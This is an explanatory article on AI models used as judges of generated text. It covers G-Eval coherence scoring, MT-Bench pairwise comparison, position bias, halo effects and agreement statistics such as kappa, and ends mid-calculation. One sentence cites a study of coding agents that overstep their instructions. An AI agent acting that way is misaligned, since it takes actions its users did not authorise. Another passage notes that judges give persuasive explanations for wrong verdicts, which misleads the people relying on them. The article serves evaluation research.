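# AI models as judges of coherence, creativity and factual accuracy, and how reliable their grades are

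## What a model judge is and how it is tested

A model judge is an AI model that grades an output, usually another model's. The output can be a summary, a chatbot's answer, a short story, a picture or a recording of speech. The grade can be a number, a label such as "correct", or a choice between two candidates. Most judges today are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and researchers often call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use the grades to rank models on benchmarks, pick training data and reward other models during training, so a flaw in the judge affects both the rankings and the trained models.

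### From word overlap to model judges

Before language models could do this work, researchers mostly scored generated text by comparing its words with a reference text that a person had written. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four consecutive words. It multiplies the geometric mean of these four shares by a penalty factor that lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ROUGE, from automatic summarization, is a family of similar scores, one of which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Both methods take little computation and give the same score every time, and they work acceptably where most good outputs use much the same words.

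In conversation, though, a sensible reply may share no words with the reference. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two friends are planning their evening and one suggests a film. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. A chatbot's reply accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out. Its BLEU score is 0 because it has no word in common with the reference. The researchers also compared such scores with people's ratings of replies on Twitter. BLEU had a correlation of about 0.34 with the ratings and ROUGE about 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. On technical-support chats, neither correlation differed reliably from zero. By contrast, ratings from two halves of the human panel correlated at about 0.95 with each other. Single-word BLEU also fell from 0.17 to 0.10 when a reply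 was much longer or shorter than the reference, while human ratings hardly changed.

Human rating avoids these problems but is slow and expensive. A language model offers an alternative because it can apply criteria written in plain words to any text, with or without a reference. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) traced the shift to model judges through 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used a model judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. The share with human ratings fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025.

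Model judges have not fully replaced older methods of evaluation. BLEU still appears in more than 80% of the machine translation papers, and papers that used a model judge were somewhat more likely than others to also report human ratings. More worryingly, only 254 of the 679 papers that used a model judge compared its verdicts with people's.

### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the procedure as combining the item to be graded with a context, which is mostly a prompt, and having a language model generate an evaluation from the two. The context normally contains the instruction that produced the output, the criteria and the required form of the verdict. It may also contain a reference answer or a source, because a judge can hardly tell whether a summary is faithful without the original article.

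Prometheus 2 (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) is an openly available judge. It receives an instruction, a response, a reference answer and a rubric, and returns written feedback followed by a score from 1 to 5. The paper cites earlier findings that the reference answer and the written feedback both bring scores closer to human ones.

The benefit of written reasons is less certain in newer tests. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, with people's preferences and reasons on five criteria, and tested twelve judges on them. Asking judges for reasons did not consistently improve their agreement with people. Judges also gave explanations that fitted their verdicts even when people had rejected those verdicts, so a coherent explanation is weak evidence that the grade is right. In addition, a program has to find the verdict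 in the judge's text, and it could do so for every verdict from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but for only 63% of those from Phi-4-mini, a small model.

The verdict takes one of two forms. In single scoring, the judge sees one output and gives it a number or a label. Scales of 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 0 to 100 are common, and a yes/no question is the simplest case. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical scheme for factual answers. The judge compares the answer with a reference and gives it 0, 2 or 4 points, then repeats this with the two texts in the opposite order. A program divides each score by 4 and averages the results, so an answer that gets 4 on one pass and 2 on the other scores 0.75.

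In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. Some versions allow a tie, and some distinguish "both good" from "both bad". Gu and colleagues report that models and people agree more closely on comparisons than on scores, which is plausible, since nobody has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. But a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is in absolute terms, and the winner may still be bad. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since five answers to one question make ten pairs. Pairwise judging is also open to position bias, a preference for the answer shown in a particular place.

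A rubric, meaning a written list of criteria, can go with either form. In Prometheus 2's single scoring, it also describes each score from 1 to 5. Rubrics matter because "better" is often ambiguous. In 225 of the comparisons that Mikhailov and colleagues collected, about a tenth, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. A judge with no criterion for such a pair has to decide for itself how to weigh them. In their tests, it made little difference on average whether all the criteria went in one prompt or each had its own, except that every judge did worse with separate prompts when the prompt also asked for reasons.

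### Prompted and trained judges

The easiest judge to build is a strong general model with a good prompt. Editing the prompt changes the criteria. But the strongest models are mostly proprietary, so outsiders do not know how they were built, and large grading jobs get expensive. Kim and colleagues give these reasons for training their own judge.

Prometheus 2 trained one copy of an open model on 100,000 responses with scores and another on 200,000 pairs of responses with a winner, then merged the two copies' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. (In its simplest form, the merge is a weighted average.) The two sets of examples covered 1,000 different criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the feedback comparing the responses in each pair. The merged model handled both formats better than a model trained on both sets at once. On FLASK, a test set with human scores, the larger version reached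 a correlation of 0.56 with people, compared with 0.42 for the model it started from and 0.68 for GPT-4, so training closed about half of the gap to GPT-4.

A reward model is a more stripped-down kind of trained judge. It learns from pairs in which one answer is marked as preferred, and it typically returns a single number with no explanation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the number a and answer B the number b, then

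probability that A is preferred = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The probability depends only on the difference between the two numbers. Equal numbers mean even odds, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scored text is preferred, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as well as possible.

Reward models can be small and still do well. In tests by Malik and colleagues, where the judge mostly had to pick the one good answer out of four, a reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 84%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from a prompt, averaged 80%. On the mathematics questions, Gemini did better, with 90% against the reward model's 78%.

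The case against specialised judges is that their skill at judging does not generalise. *JudgePanel* (2026), which presents a trained judge of its own, found that competing models built for judging did not consistently beat general models across four benchmarks.

 

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that the specialised judges all did worse on average than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model when given criteria they had not trained on, such as harm to a brand. One family of specialised judges did about as well as random guessing.

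Trained judges can also become less accurate when the models they grade change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and then had them grade answers from newer, stronger ones. Every judge lost accuracy on competition mathematics, whatever its base model and training method. Retraining on the newer answers helped. All the judges also did somewhat worse on questions that were not in their training data. A trained judge therefore suits a large job that stays the same, and needs retesting whenever the criteria or the models being graded change.

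### Agreement, correlation and kappa

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same outputs. Raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the human label match, is a simple measure, but people can easily misread it.

Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the items matches people's. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's is based on how often both raters order a pair of items the same way. Both range from −1 to 1. Suppose people give three summaries 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3. The rank correlation is 1, but the raw agreement is zero. This judge is fine for someone who only wants to know which summary is best, but far too harsh for someone who publishes everything that scores 3 or more.

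Han and colleagues had 54 models grade 1,994 answers that three experts had also graded. Thirty-six models reached a Pearson correlation (calculated from the scores themselves) of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, or more closely.

For that second test they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for luck:

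kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

"Observed" is the raw agreement. "Chance" is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. The numerator is how much the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Suppose a judge and a person each label items A or B and agree on 85% of them. If each uses the two labels equally often, they would both assign A by chance to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and both assign B to another 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

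If both instead choose A 80% of the time, they will both choose A by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the items and both choose B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. Raw agreement is 85% in both cases, but on a common scale from 1977 the first judge's agreement is "substantial" and the second's only "moderate".

When one label is much more common than the others, a judge can score well without assessing the text at all. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, people called 95% of the safety comparisons a tie. A rule that always gives the most common label was right 66% of the time across all five criteria, more often than eleven of the twelve judges. On a measure that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, the same rule scored well below most of the judges.

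Kappa can also mislead when one label is rare. If two raters each label 5 of 100 items as violations but pick entirely different ones, they still agree on 90 items. That is just below the 90.5 expected by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. The low figure is fair in one sense, since the raters never agreed on a violation, but it depends on only a few items. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, violations were rare, and some judges had kappas near or below zero despite high raw agreement. It makes sense to report raw agreement and kappa together, along with how common each label is.

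Raw agreement and kappa should also be compared on the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert verdicts, and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every item that people called a tie and the kappa apparently does not. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. They describe the three labels (A, B and tie) as balanced, and with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa above 0.75.

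### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same item again, and valid if its score measures the quality the score is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

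A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly reliable, because it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same pair, but its verdicts are worthless. If the better answer comes first half the time, the judge is right half the time and its kappa is exactly 0. On a test set that always lists the better answer first, it would score 100%. RewardBench, a popular test for reward models, stores its pairs this way, so Norman and colleagues had to shuffle them. Two of the models they tested showed a milder form of this bias. They repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but clearly favoured one position.

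Averaging many runs reduces random error but not systematic error. To counter a judge's tendency to favor the answer shown first or second, researchers can show each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only when the judge picks the same answer both times. They can estimate other systematic errors from a set of human labels and then correct for them.

Validity also depends on the criterion. Yang and colleagues gathered the published comparisons between model judges and people and found moderately high correlations for overall quality, but medians near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Chehbouni and colleagues point to a likely cause, which is that models tend to conflate distinct criteria, so a fluency score partly reflects relevance. A judge that agrees well with people on overall quality may therefore be poor at grading any particular quality.

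### The human standard

All of these tests treat the human label as the right answer, but people also disagree with one another. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed how papers report human evaluation and found that only about half include the guidelines that raters followed. Even on yes/no questions about what a paper reports, their own annotators, after three weeks of training, agreed with the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

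Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness or fatigue, but some of it will not go away with better training. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that many items have several "correct" ratings, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. It gives examples from toxicity, helpfulness and even factuality.

A fairer test compares the judge with a single human rater, measuring each against other human raters. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, did this for three sets of software ratings, which covered summaries of code, notes explaining a code change, and the readability of code. They held out one rater at a time, measured how well that rater matched the median of the others, and compared the result with how well the judge matched the panel. The raters often disagreed with each other. When six people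 rated how well a note described a change, all six gave the same score on only 8.5% of the notes.

Against this baseline, the best judges from the original studies did worse overall than a human rater on all three sets. Much of their apparent advantage over people on the most disputed items was an artefact of how those items were selected. Choosing items because raters disagree on them guarantees those raters a poor score, so anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection looks better by comparison. On the code summaries, a held-out human put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

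Han and colleagues found that half of their 54 models performed at or above the human level. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The judges in Han's study had a reference answer to check against, and the human experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80. The readability raters had no reference answer and barely agreed, with a score of 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa but suited to larger panels.

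## G-Eval: scoring the coherence of summaries

A judge of coherence works from a description of coherence, with no reference answer to compare the text with. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed a way for a general language model to turn such a description into a score. G-Eval is an early example of single scoring, and researchers still used it as a baseline in 2026.

### From a definition to a score

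Under this prompt, the judge rates one summary of a news article on one quality, from 1 to 5. The prompt defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences". A good summary builds up information about a topic from sentence to sentence, rather than being a heap of related facts.

Next, the model writes its own evaluation steps. For coherence, it wrote three: read the article and find its key points, check that the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and give a score. The second step goes beyond the definition of coherence, because covering the key points is a matter of relevance, which G-Eval grades separately. A summary can be coherent and still leave out the article's key points.

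Finally, the judge receives the definition, the steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a form that has room only for a score. Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with using that number directly. On some tasks the judge gives nearly everything the same score, such as 3, and it usually answers in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Many summaries therefore tie. G-Eval gets around this with the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

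score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

If the probabilities are 0.2 for a score of 3, 0.5 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, the weighted score is (0.2 × 3) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 5) = 4.1. A second summary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same scores gets 3.9. Both summaries would get a 4 if the judge reported only its most likely score, but the weighted scores put the first slightly ahead.

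GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 scores for each summary and used the frequency of each score instead. This adds some noise. In the example, estimates from 20 samples would typically be off by about 0.16 and would put the two summaries in the wrong order about 15% of the time.

### The 2023 results on SummEval

SummEval is a 2021 dataset of 1,600 summaries, which 16 models produced from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Experts rated every summary on four qualities: coherence, consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether the summary picks the right content). Crowd workers rated summaries too, but researchers normally use the experts' ratings as the standard.

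The table shows Spearman correlations with the experts, as Liu and colleagues reported them in 2023.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 |
| UniEval (trained judge) | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |

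(The paper's headline average for GPT-4 is 0.514, but the four figures in its row average 0.536.)

UniEval, from 2022, was trained for the same job and is built on T5, a much smaller language model. It asks a question about the text for each quality and calculates a score from the answer. It did about as well as G-Eval with GPT-4 on coherence, and it beat G-Eval with GPT-3.5 on all four qualities. G-Eval's prompt therefore did not make up for a weaker model, and even with GPT-4 it beat UniEval mostly on relevance and factual consistency. On QAGS, a separate test of factual consistency, G-Eval averaged 0.611 with GPT-4 and 0.461 with GPT-3.5, while UniEval averaged 0.575.

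The weighting raised GPT-3.5's coherence correlation considerably, from 0.359 to 0.440, but GPT-4's only from 0.560 to 0.582. On Kendall's correlation, GPT-4 did slightly better with whole-number scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ties. A tied pair counts neither for nor against the judge, so a judge that produces many ties avoids many possible mistakes.

The self-written steps added about as little, raising GPT-4 from 0.564 to 0.582 on coherence. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that such steps do not always help. They found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings, instead of allowing only a number as G-Eval does, consistently brought them closer to people's ratings.

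### Uneven use of the scale

A finer scale avoids ties with less computation, since it needs only one answer per summary. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared several scales with GPT-4 on SummEval. For coherence, a single whole-number score from 1 to 5 had a Kendall correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores. Averaging ten such scores, which approximates G-Eval's weighting, raised this to 0.42, but a single score from 1 to 10 reached 0.45.

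With a 100-point scale, the correlation for coherence rose slightly, to 0.46, but the average over all four qualities fell from 0.43 to 0.38. The judges used only part of the scale. Of 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most fell between 70 and 100, almost none were below 60, and 90 and 95 were far more common than a number like 92. A summary that scores 95 is probably better than one that scores 70, but a gap of two or three points may only reflect the model's tendency to give round numbers.

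Newer models also tend to give scores near the top of the scale. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Claude Opus and GPT-5.1 gave one system's output average coherence scores of 4.91 and 4.94, apparently out of 5, while people gave it 4.16. Averages that high leave hardly any room to distinguish good output from very good output.

Judges also differ in how harsh they are, which correlation doesn't measure. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a maximum of 1,000 points. All twelve had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. But on average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score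 for the same essays by 133 points.

This matters when someone sets a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under human scoring but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to correct the model's average score, which cut the wrongful fails to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed. A coherence score of 4.1 is similarly hard to interpret without other scores from the same version of the same judge.

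Averaging repeated scores does not correct a model that grades too harshly. Sunkavalli found that nine of the twelve models were already consistent enough after one call, and that averaging more calls made the scores steadier but no more accurate. Stureborg and colleagues had found GPT-4 less consistent. Its repeated scores for the same summary agreed less well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59) than different human raters did with one another (0.66).

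### Spillover between qualities

Asking for all the scores at once saves money, but a language model generates each word from the words before it, so its score for coherence influences the next score. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 grade all four SummEval qualities in a single answer, its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 in the human ratings. The order of the qualities also mattered. GPT-3.5's Kendall correlation with the experts on coherence was 0.400 when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came last.

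G-Eval prevents influence by this route by covering one quality per prompt, as do others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the problem as a reason for judging each criterion separately in its main tests. Sunkavalli measured how much a judge's sub-scores for an essay moved together beyond what the essay's quality explained. When each sub-score had a separate call, the median of this measure across six inexpensive judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so about half of the effect remained.

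People do this too, and psychologists call it the halo effect. On two sets of English essays that both models and people had graded, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the worse of two trained human raters. Sunkavalli's original comparison, which used different essays for models and people, had suggested that the effect was stronger in models, and he considers the question open.

A judge can also apply the wrong criterion even when each quality has its own prompt. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found that GPT-3.5's scores for one quality sometimes matched people's ratings of a different quality better than people's ratings of that one. Its explanations also included remarks about qualities that the prompt had not mentioned.

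### Newer models and longer texts

In November 2026, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* retested 320 of the SummEval summaries with Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, so its figures are not directly comparable with the correlations from 2023. Agreement with the experts on coherence was 0.50 for Gemma-3 and 0.59 for Qwen-3.5. On factual consistency, it was 0.64 for Gemma-3 and 0.53 for Qwen-3.5. The experts agreed more with one another than with either model on both qualities.

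On fluency, agreement was worse than chance, at −0.42 and −0.11, and crowd workers also did badly, at −0.39. The study's rubric may partly explain these scores, because it penalises formatting problems and all the SummEval summaries are in lower case. Unlike a correlation, alpha falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another, so a judge that marked every summary down for missing capitals would score poorly even if it ranked them well.

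SummEval's summaries are short, and there is less evidence on long texts. *Agenda-based Narrative Extraction* (2026) joined the full text of several articles into one narrative and had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 grade the result from 1 to 10. The two models' coherence scores correlated at only 0.53. They agreed much more closely (0.88) on whether a narrative supported a given agenda, so length alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Neither correlation measures how well the models agree with people.

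### Coherence or general polish?

Part of the difficulty is that "coherence" means different things in different prompts. The definition in *TrustJudge* (2025) includes "overall readability", which would cover spelling and sentence length. The narrative study includes completeness. In Amazon's grading service, it means clear, organised ideas without contradictions.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, used Amazon's version, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Five models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of what maths teachers meant in interviews, and people rated a sample for accuracy, nuance and coherence. Of the judge's five scores, coherence came closest to the human ratings of the models, although the size of the scores differed a lot. A single sentence has little to organise, so the coherence score may have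 measured general quality rather than how well ideas were organised. One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also often stopped mid-sentence, which would count against it on almost any criterion.

Stureborg and colleagues found more direct signs that GPT-4 gives higher scores to polished writing. They measured each summary's perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text easy to predict. Summaries that GPT-4 gave 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, and those it gave 5 averaged 5.34. For summaries given the same scores by experts, the averages were much closer, at 6.80 and 6.36. GPT-4 also gave higher coherence scores when the original article was more predictable, which has nothing to do with how well it was summarised. A bias towards familiar wording might also help explain why G-Eval scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even where people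 preferred the human version.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a judge responds to the quality it is supposed to grade. The verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves that quality unchanged, and it should change when a small edit alters the quality. Both conditions are necessary because a judge that always gives the same score would meet the first.

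They applied the test to one quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim, such as by turning "some" into "all", and others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, the level of formality or the order of the clauses. Three annotators independently judged whether each edit made the sentence claim too much, and the researchers kept only the edits that most annotators agreed had the intended effect. That left 246 overclaiming edits and 96 controls. The researchers dropped two further kinds of control, padding and added detail, because the annotators could not agree on them.

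Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers set each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after the control edits. On average, 94.5% did. But the judges changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that overstated a claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, at 56%, while Llama 4 Scout's was 9%. All seven caught more of the edits that widened a claim (38% on average) than of those that made it more certain (26%). Most of the judges were small or low-cost models, so a stronger one might do better. The abstract also reports an effect of telling models to be accurate, but the researchers had not measured it.

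The experiment did not involve coherence, but it shows that a score can be very stable and still not reflect most changes in the quality it is named after. Agreement with human labels doesn't prove that a judge measures that quality either. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and letter sequences. On four public sets of answer pairs, these classifiers picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of a judge's agreement with human labels could also come from such features.

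Hu and colleagues had already run a similar test that did include coherence. They damaged 1,000 short texts in 18 ways and had people check which qualities each kind of damage should affect. One kind of damage was reordering the sentences, so that a summary about a man choosing a tablet began with his plan to call a friend "to talk about it", before mentioning the tablet. Reordering lowered the coherence scores GPT-3.5 gave by an average of only 0.15 points. Spelling mistakes, which should not affect coherence, lowered them by 1.16, and contradicting the source lowered them by 2.91.

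Better instructions hardly helped. GPT-3.5 behaved much the same whether the definition of the criterion was detailed or little more than its name, and telling it to consider only that criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. GPT-4 reacted more to damage that should affect the score, but it also overreacted more to grammatical errors and contradictions.

Current models can detect breakdowns in coherence. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), G-Eval and a simpler coherence judge, both running on Qwen3.5-27B, detected all nine kinds of damage at the highest severity. However, the test compared average scores for collections of texts, which is easier than grading a single text, and a judge that marked down any kind of flaw would also have passed.

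## MT-Bench: choosing the better of two chatbot answers

G-Eval scores one text at a time, but chatbot developers often need to know whether people would prefer one model's answers to another's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, the most widely used test of whether a judge can predict these preferences.

### The questions, the prompt and the votes

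MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered all the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4.

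The judge sees a question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The prompt tells it to consider the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" of each, to write a short explanation, and then to choose A, B or a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The prompt doesn't give weights for the criteria, so the judge has to decide whether a detailed answer with a mistake is better than a brief answer with no mistakes.

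Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the same answers under nearly the same instructions and cast about 3,000 votes. When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the website showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. It could also mean that people are easily persuaded, since AI judges can write coherent explanations for wrong verdicts.

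### Agreement with and without ties

The study's best-known finding is that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons (excluding ties), about as often as people agreed with one another. The table gives the results for the 80 opening questions.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

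Leaving out ties removes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. At least one of the two called a tie in each of these, but the published figures imply that both did in only about a third of them. Pairs of people agreed on ties no more often, at roughly 27%.

GPT-4 therefore agrees with humans about as often as humans agree with each other, whether or not ties are counted. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, the rates were 66% and 67% respectively. But "over 80%" describes only the cases where both sides had a clear preference. Agreement also rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

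A judge can also beat the rate at which humans agree with each other just by siding with the majority. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individual voters 81% of the time with ties included and 90% with them excluded. On the opening questions, GPT-4 was 15 percentage points below the first figure and 5 below the second.

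Leaving out ties inflates agreement rates, especially for weaker judges. Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted, so excluding ties removes the cases where a judge contradicted itself. They also tested judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better answer. Without ties, GPT-3.5 agreed with visitors 83% of the time, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties, the rates were 54% for GPT-3.5 and 64% for GPT-4.

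### Position bias

Many of these contradictions come from position bias. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. Claude-v1 gave a consistent verdict on only 24% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first on 75%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46%. GPT-4 was consistent on 65%, and it favoured the first answer on 30% and the second on 5%.

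In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred the first answer in both orders, and both times it explained that this answer was more detailed.

Renaming the assistants reduced the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer from 75% to 11%, which suggests that its bias was mostly toward the label "Assistant A".

This was a hard test, because two answers from the same model are often equally good. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict after the swap 99% of the time. For GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were closer in quality, the figure was 68%. Position bias therefore most affects comparisons between similar models, and those comparisons decide the top of a leaderboard. Verdicts were also more consistent on maths pairs (86%) than on humanities pairs (36%).

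Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers doesn't seem to help much. GPT-4 was consistent on 62.5% of pairs with a shorter prompt that left out this instruction and the request for an explanation. Adding three worked examples to the full prompt raised its consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments and records a tie whenever the verdict flips, whether the answers are equally good or the judge failed to identify the better one. Randomising the order needs only one judgment per pair and evens out the bias over many questions, but any single verdict may still depend on position.

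### Twenty-one newer judges

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench (a set of answer pairs in which one is objectively correct) and RewardBench. The 118 runs produced about 541,000 judgments. Where they could, the researchers switched off or limited the reasoning that many newer models write before they answer, so some of these judges might do better in ordinary use.

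The table shows a selection of results, all from MT-Bench except those in the last column. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer labelled A, when the judge compares every pair in both orders. A judge with no preference for either position scores 0, and one that always picks the same position scores 0.5. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which swapping the answers changes the verdict. Repeatability is the agreement between repeated runs on the same items, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

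| Judge | Kappa | Position bias | Flip rate | Repeatability | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.977 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.958 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.954 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.932 | 0.606 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.988 | 0.578 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.888 | 0.715 |
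| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.992 | 0.289 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, 0.511, with raw agreement of 0.849. Every judge's kappa was between 0.34 and 0.41 lower than its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they say is higher when labels are balanced. But when both raters use the labels at the same rates, balance makes chance agreement as low as possible. With two equally common labels, raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69, which two raters would reach if the labels were so unbalanced that both gave the same one of two labels about 81% of the time.

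It is much more likely that the kappa includes the ties that the agreement figure leaves out. If A, B and tie are equally common, chance agreement is 1/3, and a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of

0.511 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/3 = 0.67

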